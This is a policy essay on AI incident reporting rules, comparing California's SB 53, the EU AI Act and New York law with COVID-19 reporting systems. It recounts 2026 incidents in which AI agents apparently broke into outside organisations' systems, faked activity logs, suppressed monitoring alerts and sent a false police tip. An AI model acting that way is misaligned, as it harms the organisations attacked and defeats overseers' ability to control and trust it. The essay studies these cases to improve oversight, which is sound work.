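A common format makes it possible to combine reports from different places. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which countries can adapt to their own laws. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected and the system involved. The framework suits international comparisons of many kinds of AI harm better than emergency notices, because a developer shouldn't have to complete 29 fields while an agent is still inside a hospital's network. The developer could send a few lines first and fill in the rest as it learns more.

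The format also has to suit AI incidents. A field for "date of incident" is ambiguous if an agent was active for three weeks, and a single field for "system" can't show that a contractor ran the test on another company's model. The main lesson of the American dashboards is to define each field and record where its contents came from. An AI incident report could state that the date came from the agent's logs and the description of the damage came from the victim.

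Even a complete form is only a summary, so investigators also need the original records. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, nobody would have known about the incident unless the victim had noticed it.

Victims also need to keep records. The Medicare email arrived 83 days after the break-in, so an organisation that deletes its server logs after 60 days would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account. This is a strong reason to send a first notice quickly, even if it contains little more than a request to keep logs.

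As soon as developers suspect an incident, they should have to preserve the agents' logs, the exact version of the model, its instructions and the settings of the test environment. The settings matter because a mistake in them may have given the agents internet access. At least one copy should be stored where agents can't alter it, since METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their activity logs.

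### One portal or several

From January, developers may have to report the same incident to four offices in three American states. This takes effort, but the bigger problem is that the four reports may differ, for example if only one includes a later update. Anyone who adds up the states' figures may also count the incident several times.

In South Africa's Eastern Cape province, districts learned of COVID-19 cases directly from local doctors and laboratories, and also from a national database by way of the province. The provincial and district figures disagreed from day to day, partly because some cases hadn't reached the national platform yet and others may have been assigned to the wrong province. *Public health surveillance perspectives from provincial COVID-19 experiences, South Africa 2021* (Chingonzoh, Gixela and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff held regular meetings to deal with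 the differences. Missing addresses made this harder, and the share of tests that officials couldn't assign to a district rose from 15% to 22% between October 2020 and January 2021.

The duplication was useful because the local networks gave districts near-real-time information that the national route couldn't. England's more centralised system avoided much of this confusion, but a single spreadsheet running out of rows could interrupt contact tracing across the country.

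The best arrangement for AI incident reports is probably one online form that sends copies to every authority entitled to the report, under a single incident number. Each authority could then see the same updates, and statisticians could remove duplicates. For emergencies there should also be a telephone line that doesn't depend on the form. The states could set this up by agreement, without waiting for Congress, since their definitions of a reportable incident are already nearly identical.

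Requiring more than one party to report would also help. Doctors and laboratories often both report the same case of a disease, so an authority that receives one report can tell that the other is missing. If Google and Irregular had both been required to report the Gemini break-ins, an authority that heard from only one would have known to ask the other.

### Whether anyone is able to respond

After OpenAI's email arrived, the Australian government added delays of its own. Services Australia read the email on a Friday and began checks the following Monday. It confirmed the security hole on Tuesday 15 September and, according to Bot Mutiny, first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age reports that news of the incident took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and three other bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute.

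Services Australia already had a security centre that worked around the clock, but nobody had arranged for the public inbox to alert it. An automatic alert for emails from AI companies might have helped with the first day and a half, when more analysts wouldn't have made much difference. Regulators about to receive AI incident reports could easily check for the same gap by sending themselves a fake report on a Saturday night and timing the response.

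Staff numbers matter more when reports arrive together. England's contact tracing service began with 25,000 tracers, but Fetzer and Graeber found that its performance still got worse in districts where more cases arrived late, probably because the backlog took time away from new cases. AI companies disclosed many of their 2026 incidents in batches, so an agency with enough staff for an average month could easily fall behind after one company searched its old records. The agency would need criteria for which reports to read first, such as whether the agent is still active and whether the victim has been told.

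The agency also needs the power to ask follow-up questions. SB 53 doesn't specifically authorize Cal OES to demand an agent's logs or question the engineers. The state's attorney general can investigate and sue, but a lawsuit would take a long time to establish why an agent had internet access.

The EU's AI Office is much better equipped. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. When officials judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient, they could open an investigation. A report with as little detail could have satisfied California's four-item form. The AI Office still has to establish that the Act covers the attack, because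 an unreleased model may have carried out most of it, and a long dispute over that could delay the investigation.

### Sharing the report

An authority that can investigate may still be unable to warn the people at risk. SB 53 lists the bodies with which California officials may share incident reports, and the list doesn't include other developers or foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in to Cal OES, the agency would presumably have had to ask federal officials to tell Australia.

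Warnings to other developers can be just as important. Irregular could warn all the companies whose tests shared the same security issues, because it worked with each of them. When no contractor works with all the affected companies, only an authority that receives reports from several of them can see that they share a problem. The law should let the authority send a short technical warning to every developer at once, without naming the reporting company or revealing its trade secrets.

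Similarly, when health departments trace food poisoning to one supplier's lettuce, they can warn every restaurant that bought it without publishing the patients' medical records.

### Voluntary and mandatory investigations

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct in the Hugging Face attack comes from METR's investigation, which OpenAI had no legal duty to allow. METR is a nonprofit and can't compel anyone to hand over records or answer questions. Its important findings about the faked logs contradicted the simplest explanation, that the agents had merely been persistent. But much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's staff handled the earlier warnings comes from the company's own technical report and a talk by its employees. A voluntary inquiry is weakest when it examines decisions that might embarrass the company that allowed it.

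Another limit is that the receiver may see only what the company collects. Anthropic assembled the transcripts that METR was to review, and its first search missed some runs. A less careful company could have left those runs out, and METR might not have known that anything was missing.

Some people have therefore proposed an official investigator for AI, usually modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which must determine the cause of every civil aircraft accident in the United States. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a similar board for algorithms in 2016. The transportation board can subpoena evidence, and because it is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. An AI equivalent could have examined OpenAI's decisions, Services Australia's handling of the email and any gaps in the rules in a single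 investigation.

The Australian government responded to the Medicare incident with a taskforce and a "rapid review" by its agencies. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Senators obtained the emails only because one of them asked for the documents. A law that required an investigation after any serious break-in would routinely produce this kind of timeline.

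Companies and researchers were already examining tens of thousands of concerning episodes in September 2026, too many for an investigator to look into each one. A law could require an investigation whenever an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission, and let the investigator choose a sample of the rest. The required investigations would include the Medicare and Google break-ins. They might not include the false tip in Philadelphia, since the model used a form open to anyone, but the investigator could still choose it if similar submissions kept appearing.

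## The burden of reporting and how the rules are changed

California requires a developer to report four items of information about an AI incident, which is too few for anyone to investigate it. During the pandemic, the US government asked hospitals for far more. By June 2021, it was asking them 116 questions about COVID-19, some of them optional, and it wanted daily answers to more than 50. These figures come from *HHS’s Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

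The hospital questions also changed every few weeks, which left staff little time to adapt. SB 53, by contrast, is too slow to change. The definition that excluded the AI break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 was still in force in December.

### Five days' notice

American hospitals already reported infections to the CDC through the National Healthcare Safety Network, which staff had used for 15 years and were comfortable with, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2020). In March 2020 the White House asked hospitals to send it their COVID-19 cases and bed numbers too. In April the health department, HHS, launched its own database and gave hospitals a choice of ways to submit data to it, including the CDC's system and a new one run by a private contractor, TeleTracking.

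In a memo dated 10 July, HHS told hospitals that from 15 July they were to stop using the CDC's system for this data. The American Hospital Association (2020) explained the change to its members in a bulletin on 13 July, two days before it took effect.

HHS made the switch for an understandable reason. It wanted to know where supplies of remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, were going, and the White House told the CDC to add questions about this within four days. The CDC replied that it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which a federal agency generally can't question more than ten members of the public without first taking steps such as seeking comment on the burden. HHS also considered the CDC's hospital data incomplete. The CDC's director and HHS's chief information officer argued that the switch would reduce duplicate reporting and let officials add new questions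 quickly (Redfield and Arrieta, in *Remarks on HHS Protect*).

The trouble began with a system that couldn't adapt. A law meant to spare people needless paperwork also delayed a question that officials considered urgent. HHS got around the delay, but hospitals lost the law's protection. The department began seeking public comment on the burden in September, after hospitals had been using the new arrangements for weeks.

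The new form had a different layout and new questions, and HHS insisted on daily answers, although reporting staff at smaller hospitals often had weekends off (Talking Points Memo, *HHS’ Last-Minute Order To Hospitals On COVID Data Created Weeks Of Chaos*). On 31 July, 34 current and former members of a federal advisory committee on infection control warned of "serious consequences on data integrity" (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *CDC COVID-19 Database Retired*). Several groups later told GAO that they trusted the CDC's data more than HHS's. HHS replied that it checked for negative values and other anomalies.

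Unclear definitions made reporting harder. HHS launched its database in April without a data dictionary, the document that defines each field. Officials in one state told GAO that 80% of the questions they received from hospitals were about definitions, such as what counted as an intensive care bed.

HHS kept adding questions, on influenza cases in December 2020, two more drugs and staff vaccinations in January 2021, and another drug combination in April. It also put more pressure on hospitals to answer. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2020) described in a letter how HHS had made access to some COVID-19 treatments depend on submitting data. From 2 September 2020, reporting became a condition of payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that few American hospitals could survive without. By November, more than 80% of hospitals were reporting. By June 2021,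 the figure was at least 95% in every state except Alaska and Colorado. The threat of losing payment probably helped, though hospitals had also had time to learn the system.

### Two hospitals in New York

*The Impact of the Burden of COVID-19 Regulatory Reporting* (Senathirajah, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) compares a small independent hospital with 198 staffed beds and a network of 11 campuses, both in New York City. The researchers interviewed 51 people, nearly all of them at the two institutions, and used the federal change log to count how often the requirements changed.

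Between 27 April 2020 and 10 June 2021, the federal requirements changed on 23 dates, or about once every two and a half weeks. Six of those dates were in July 2020. The number of federal data elements rose from 110 to about 170 and then fluctuated. GAO counted only 116 questions in June 2021, so the two counts may have used different methods. The researchers also counted the removal of a question as a change, because staff still had to rework their spreadsheets and routines.

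Federal questions were only part of the reporting burden. The small hospital went from five reports to 29, and 17 of its departments took part. The National Guard wanted bed numbers every 12 hours, and the medical examiner wanted to know by 3 p.m. each day how much space was left in the morgue. New York State typically announced a new requirement at 8 a.m. and expected the data by 1 p.m. the same day.

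| | Small hospital | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the reporting | Mostly clinical staff | A 50-person analytics team |
| How they got the data | Phone calls, paper, spreadsheets and copying by hand | Largely by hand at first; 90% of federal reports automated by the end of the year |
| Examples of time spent | 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on a daily state report; about two hours a day for some infectious disease staff | Two hours a day for one pharmacy worker counting medicines |

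One emergency physician, who had been putting one patient an hour on a ventilator, said, "then I was taken off to save lives by filling out spreadsheets."

Some orders also contradicted each other. The state threatened a $1 million fine for vaccinating people outside the priority groups, while the city threatened fines for leaving vaccine unused. The small hospital paused its vaccinations.

The study covers only two hospitals and relies on people's memories of events six to ten months earlier, so its hours are best read as examples. It didn't put a price on the time or try to measure its effect on patients. Still, the hours make HHS's estimate of 1.5 hours a day for each hospital look optimistic. Hospitals and software vendors who commented on that estimate also thought it was too low, partly because one report could need several people. Even 1.5 hours a day adds up to nearly 550 hours a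 year, more than a quarter of a full-time job.

### What a question costs

The cost of a question depends mostly on how often people have to answer it:

yearly cost = number of reporters × reports per year × time per report

Suppose a question takes two minutes to answer. 5,000 hospitals would spend about 61,000 hours a year answering it daily, or about 8,700 hours answering it weekly. The official who adds the question does none of this work, so it makes sense to require that official to name the decision the answer will inform.

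By that test, some of the federal questions did poorly. HHS used hospital data to divide remdesivir among the states until the end of September 2020, but the final formula, as GAO describes it, relied on each state's share of hospitalised COVID-19 patients rather than on how much of the drug hospitals had. Questions about masks, gowns and staffing did somewhat better. By June 2021 the data had shown about 2,600 possible shortages. States resolved about 1,500 of them, about 100 required federal help, and the rest needed no action. One state told GAO that its shortages were over by the time HHS called. Officials in another said that the data could show false shortages because it did not account for supplies shared by hospitals in the same group.

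A new form also makes trends harder to study. If a hospital reports 200 occupied beds on the old form and 260 on the new one, the reader can't tell whether the increase comes from more patients or a wider definition of a bed. If the same hospital fills in both forms for a month and the new figure is consistently 30% higher, an analyst can adjust the older numbers. Hospitals had been able to choose between the CDC's system and TeleTracking since April 2020, but this comparison requires the same hospitals to use both at once, and HHS's memo left no time for that.

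The amount of paperwork matters much less for AI developers. If 20 companies each spent ten hours a quarter reporting how many tasks their agents had carried out, they would spend a total of 800 hours a year. Frequent rule changes would be a bigger problem, especially for a small company without a compliance department. An engineer who has to interpret a new definition while an agent is still loose on the internet is in much the same position as the emergency physician.

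### Negative test results

In 2020 Congress required laboratories to report the result of every COVID-19 test, positive or negative, to the state or local health department within 24 hours (Manatt's *HHS Issues New COVID-19 Reporting Guidance to Hospitals, Drawing Criticism*). Reporting negatives added a great deal of work, but without them nobody could calculate the share of tests that came back positive.

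In April 2022 HHS stopped requiring negative results from rapid antigen tests. This spared schools, pharmacies and care homes a lot of work, but anyone who combined the remaining rapid results with laboratory results could overestimate the share of positive tests. Suppose a county runs 1,000 laboratory tests with 100 positives and 1,000 rapid tests with 50 positives. The true share is 7.5%, but without the rapid negatives the county reports 150 positives out of 1,050 results, or 14%. Analysts had to leave out all rapid tests to keep the series consistent.

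The federal duty to report laboratory results depended on the legal declaration of a public health emergency rather than on the need for the data. When the emergency ended on 11 May 2023, the virus was still circulating, but HHS could no longer require the results. The CDC turned to a network of volunteer laboratories to estimate the share of positive tests.

### A duty that lapsed and returned

The hospital duty ended a year later, on 30 April 2024, the expiry date that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had written into the rules. CMS wanted a permanent replacement but started late, and was still taking public comments on its proposal on 10 June. Reporting was voluntary from 1 May, as Becker's Hospital Review noted, and became compulsory again on 1 November. Anyone who compares the summer of 2024 with other years has to check which hospitals kept reporting.

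The new rule is much better than the one it replaced. CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data* (2024) lists 48 required fields, which hospitals submit once a week through the CDC's system. Hospitals can report bed numbers and current patients for Wednesday only. They report new admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (another respiratory virus) as weekly totals by age group. A hospital that sends its bed numbers automatically can skip 12 of the fields. The CDC gives reasons for each group of required fields, and it has made the questions about masks and gowns optional.

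Hospitals must also report staffing shortages, supply shortages and stocks of treatments, but only during a declared public health emergency for an infectious disease. CMS reviews submissions every 28 days and sends hospitals that don't report four warning letters before it may end their participation in Medicare (CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals*, 2024). The American Hospital Association still objected to using Medicare to enforce reporting, calling it "needlessly heavy-handed" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals push back on new rules to report capacity, COVID data*).

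### Who can change the AI rules

Most changes to California's AI reporting duties need a vote of the legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change which developers the law covered by issuing regulations. The bill's sponsors removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and instead required the Department of Technology to write an annual report.

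In that report, the California Department of Technology must make recommendations about three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to consider incidents. The department could notice that the training compute threshold misses many frontier models, but nobody has a regular duty to ask whether the definition of "critical safety incident" is too narrow. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". For incidents, the only way to update it without legislation is for Cal OES to accept federal standards in place of the state's.

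| | What officials can change without a new law | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES can accept equivalent or stricter federal incident rules | Only once such rules exist |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act | Normally at least 60 days for public comment; emergency rules can start at once but expire after 90 days |
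| European Union | The Commission can change the compute threshold by a "delegated act" | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts it |
| European Union | The Commission can revise its guidelines on how to read the AI Act | Whenever it is ready, but guidelines don't bind the courts |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend specified parts of a law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. The AI Act doesn't let the Commission change its definition of a serious incident this way. In Europe, as in California, it is therefore easier to change who must report than what they must report. The Commission can still issue guidelines on how it interprets the definition. New York's office doesn't begin work until January 2027, so nobody has tested how much it can add to what developers report.

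Rules that officials can easily change can also be easy to eliminate. The federal reporting duties under President Biden's executive order, for example, ended the day his successor revoked it.

### The 2026 proposals

On 3 August 2026, the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, became the first major developer to ask California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed the unsuccessful 2024 bill that preceded SB 53, and it supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom had signed it.

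OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. No current AI reporting deadline requires companies to look for incidents, so the monitoring requirement would be an improvement. OpenAI would define these incidents as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information.

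This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" might also cover near misses. But the model has to threaten both security controls and confidential information, which would exclude several other incidents from 2026. Claude didn't bypass any controls when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the form was open to everyone. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over may have held nothing confidential. An agent that damaged a hospital's computers without reading any files might not count either. The legislature could fix this by replacing "and" with "or" and adding damage to systems.

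Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. A Business Insider writer suspected that the message was convenient for OpenAI, which could describe its unreleased models as frighteningly capable and then take credit for slowing them down. Both may be right, and the amendment is worth judging on its wording.

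OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the legislature acts in 2027, a gap that became public in July 2026 will have lasted at least several months and possibly more than a year.

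### Rulemaking power and its limits

Arnold and Llerena argue that legislators should give an agency narrowly defined power to make rules about incident reports and about models the public can't use. Authorities often don't know which details they need until something serious has happened, so legislators can't be expected to guess them in advance. Singer and colleagues add that governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence for later policy, but it can't produce much evidence about incidents if almost no events meet its definition of one.

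Hospitals' experience is a good reason for caution about letting agencies change reporting rules. HHS had wide discretion over the questions it asked, and changed them on 23 dates in 14 months. AI developers need to know what to log before an incident happens, because they can't easily recover data they didn't know they would need. Rules that carry large fines should also be predictable. But a fixed law becomes outdated. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours a limited statute, but accepts that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

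A reasonable compromise would let the legislature decide the penalties and the broad kinds of event that developers must report, and let an agency change the form and clarify definitions within those limits. To stop the form from growing, the legislature could cap the number of questions. Once the form reached the cap, the agency would have to drop a question before adding another. The agency could make routine changes on two fixed dates a year, with 60 days' notice, and collect both the old and new versions for one quarter.

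For urgent needs, Cal OES could use temporary modules like those in the 2024 hospital rule. For example, on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it could have required every frontier developer to search its past tests for runs with internet access and report any break-ins within three weeks. Anthropic searched voluntarily, but Google didn't confirm its incidents until September. With the module, Cal OES would have received the same information from every company at about the same time.

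It is difficult to decide what should switch a module on. Hospitals have extra duties when a government declares a public health emergency, but no AI law has an equivalent declaration. If the agency can declare an emergency whenever it likes, temporary questions may become permanent. A better trigger would be a confirmed break-in at an outside organisation, or similar reports from two developers. Each module should end after 90 days unless the agency publishes a reason to renew it.

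Expiry dates are less suitable for core reporting duties. The hospital reporting duty lapsed for six months even though CMS wanted to keep it. If legislators do want an expiry date, they should require the agency to begin its review at least a year before that date, and let the old duty continue until the agency decides.

Automation would help most with the routine numbers. Senathirajah and colleagues contrast the small hospital's hours of manual work with automated data extraction that takes ten minutes, and point out that automated reports are also easier to change. AI companies already have the software to count agent tasks, so they could submit these totals automatically. Someone would still have to write the part of a report about whether a model deceived its developer, because software can't settle that question.

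An emergency module also has to work the first time it is used. The researchers suggest using each influenza season to practise automated hospital reporting. An AI agency could run a similar exercise once a year, in which it sends developers a temporary module about an invented incident and asks which questions they couldn't answer.

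## Why reporters hold back

A company can know about a reportable event, understand the rules and still decide not to report it. Reporting may bring lawsuits, bad publicity and new restrictions, while staying silent has no consequences unless somebody finds out. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a mandate for AI will get only limited or superficial compliance unless it suits the incentives of those who have to report. They list penalties and protections among the six things the designers of a reporting system must specify, along with basics such as the deadline.

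### The reporter's choice

An organisation that cares only about its own costs will report an event when

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost if discovered

Reporting an event exposes reporters to liability, lost reputation and restrictions. If they keep quiet and the event is discovered, they usually face all of these, plus any penalty for not reporting it.

Suppose an incident would cost a developer $50 million once it became public, and the penalty for not reporting it is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in New York and Illinois. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the incident, staying silent has an expected cost of $10.2 million (20% of $51 million), while reporting costs $50 million. With a penalty that small, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 98%.

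The table shows how three changes to the rules would affect this invented case.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 20% | $51 million | $10.2 million |
| Penalty rises to $100 million | $50 million | 20% | $150 million | $30 million |
| Better detection | $50 million | 60% | $51 million | $30.6 million |
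| Legal protection for those who report | $20 million | 20% | $51 million | $10.2 million |

None of these changes is enough by itself, but any two of them would make reporting the cheaper choice.

The model leaves out the many companies that report because the law requires it or because they want to warn others. It also treats an organisation as one person, but an employee who raises the alarm may lose her job within a week, while a fine for not reporting would come out of the company's profits years later.

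### Concealment and punishment in the pandemic

Police in Wuhan punished one of the first people to warn others about COVID-19. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in a private chat about a SARS-like illness at his hospital. On 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. He caught the virus and died of it on 7 February. An inquiry by China's National Supervisory Commission, an anti-corruption agency, concluded in March that the reprimand had been improper, and the police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

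The city government was also slow to release information. In mid-January its health commission announced no new cases for several days, while Hubei's provincial congress was meeting and hospitals were treating more patients. On 27 January the mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted on state television that the city had not released information in time, and said that a local government needed authorisation before releasing it.

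It is less clear who held information back and how much they knew. Strict early criteria for counting cases and a shortage of tests could also have kept the official case count from rising. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, found that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. China's government maintains that it shared information openly and promptly.

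A local official may wait because most clusters of pneumonia fade out, so in the first days silence seems unlikely to be discovered. But a report would certainly disrupt a political meeting and might anger superiors. The penalty for silence came later, when the Communist Party leaders of Hubei and Wuhan lost their posts on 13 February.

South Africa reported quickly, and other governments responded with travel bans. It told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would stop flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and dozens of others soon imposed restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch officials later found the variant in a sample from 19 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa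 reported it.

Governments that imposed travel bans said they were buying time to prepare. The WHO's emergency committee concluded in January 2022 that the bans had failed to limit Omicron's spread, though they may have delayed the first cases in some countries by a few days. Nobody knows whether the bans have made other governments more reluctant to report. South Africa kept publishing genetic data, but a health minister elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a country that sequences fewer samples is less likely to face a travel ban.

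New York's state government held back figures that could have embarrassed it. Its published count of nursing-home deaths from COVID-19 left out residents who had died after moving to a hospital. On 28 January 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that the health department might have undercounted by as much as 50%. Her office had asked 62 homes, about a tenth of the state's total, for their figures. They reported 1,914 deaths, compared with 1,229 in the department's figures for the same homes. The homes' total was 56% higher, so the department had left out 36% of the deaths they reported. Within hours the department released statewide figures that raised the total from about 8,900 to more than 12,700.

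The undercount is well established, and a 2022 audit by the state comptroller also found that the department had left out about 4,100 deaths. The dispute is about why officials withheld the figures. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration said that the state's overall toll already included the hospital deaths and that it needed time to check the nursing-home figures. But in February 2021 his top aide, Melissa DeRosa, told legislators that officials "froze" when the legislature asked for the data, because the federal Justice Department was also asking and officials weren't sure whether their answers were "going to be used against us". Cuomo denied hiding deaths, and Manhattan prosecutors closed an investigation in January 2022 without charging him.

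### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

AI developers have the same reason to worry about being candid as DeRosa's colleagues did. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these details could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, nearly four months after the company publicly took responsibility for it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation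 by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

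According to a summary of the complaint on LessWrong (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*), Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on its law of public nuisance, which covers activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community. The claims don't depend on SB 53, and state officials had said the attack didn't meet that law's reporting threshold. A company can therefore be sued over an incident it had no duty to report. Most other states' suits against OpenAI treat ChatGPT's users as the main victims, while California's focuses on the public and the owners of the systems that agents attacked.

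Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it gained improperly and give up profits from those practices. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count many more, such as one for each customer who relied on a misleading statement. Even then, the court orders and the claim on profits could easily cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

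Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that he cites the company's October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another developer might read the complaint and advise publishing less.

But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. He alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had made only 27 of these incidents public. Staying silent about the original attack might not have helped OpenAI either. Hugging Face had already found and announced the intrusion, so there was a good chance that someone would trace it to OpenAI. The company kept disclosing incidents in October, after Bonta had subpoenaed it. This is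 some evidence that legal pressure doesn't stop disclosure, although a subpoena also makes hidden incidents more likely to come out, which gives a company less reason to stay silent.

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. After the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asserting that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It is hard to tell how much of this scrutiny came from OpenAI's candour and how much from the attack itself, which was more serious than most incidents other companies have disclosed.

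A company can also be open about an incident while limiting what outsiders learn about its own conduct. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. The investigation covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had acknowledged seeing irregular activity in May. Whatever the reason, these limits excluded much of what a plaintiff would want to know.

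Developers also worry about competitors. A detailed report might reveal how a developer trains its agents, or give customers a reason to switch to a rival that has reported nothing. Developers have tried to manage this among themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that lets companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and outsiders know little about how the companies use it.

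### The incentive to look less

Developers also decide whether to look for problems in the first place. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report a risk only when it has assessed it, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly.

Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding something that would cost the developer $50 million to report. The expected cost of testing is $7 million. If the developer doesn't test, it pays nothing now and has nothing to report. Raising the penalty for concealment wouldn't change this, because the developer can't conceal what it doesn't know. It could even discourage testing if managers came to see knowledge as a legal risk. A sensible developer would still run many tests, since releasing a dangerous model could cost far more, but it might skip the tests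 most likely to produce results it would have to report.

SB 53's summaries of the risks from internal use have this weakness. A minimum standard for the assessments behind the summaries would help, as would a rule that treats not running a required test as seriously as not reporting its result.

Enforcing promises creates a similar problem. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and they can face a penalty if they don't. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. If the group is right, enforcing the commitment seems fair. But a developer that had promised less would have had less to violate, so the law also needs to specify what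 every framework must include.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

A safe harbour legally protects people who meet certain conditions, such as reporting early and truthfully. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one for AI developers in 2024 because fear of liability could make them reluctant to share information. In September 2026, GovAI recommended that governments pilot one.

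The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect a negligent company from claims by the people it has harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal for federal testing of new models, treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the developer's other duties. A developer would have much less reason to be careful if it could switch off its monitoring, let its agents break into a hospital's systems and then avoid paying damages by reporting the incident.

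Existing safe harbours are narrower than that. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator that could suspend their licences. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspension. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify. Once the reporting duty in the 2022 federal law on cyberattacks takes effect, litigants won't be able to use a company's report as evidence, but they can still sue over the attack and obtain the company's logs.

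The second approach would suit AI incidents better when someone has been harmed, because the victim keeps the right to compensation. But it would remove less of the legal risk of reporting, because the underlying facts would remain available as evidence. No state can offer complete protection. If California promised not to use a report against OpenAI, Pennsylvania could still sue.

Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging to companies without changing anyone's liability. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Arnold and Llerena want clear rules that protect companies' secrets. But they also say that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face attack. Those experts could do this because the facts were public. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict officials from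 passing on what they learn about models that companies use internally, since the federal government may be best able to act on that information.

The New York case is a good argument against permanent secrecy. In February 2021 a court ordered the health department to release its full nursing-home data after a think tank sued under the state's public records law. If the law had exempted those records, the department could have kept deciding what to publish. An exemption that expires after a fixed period would avoid that problem.

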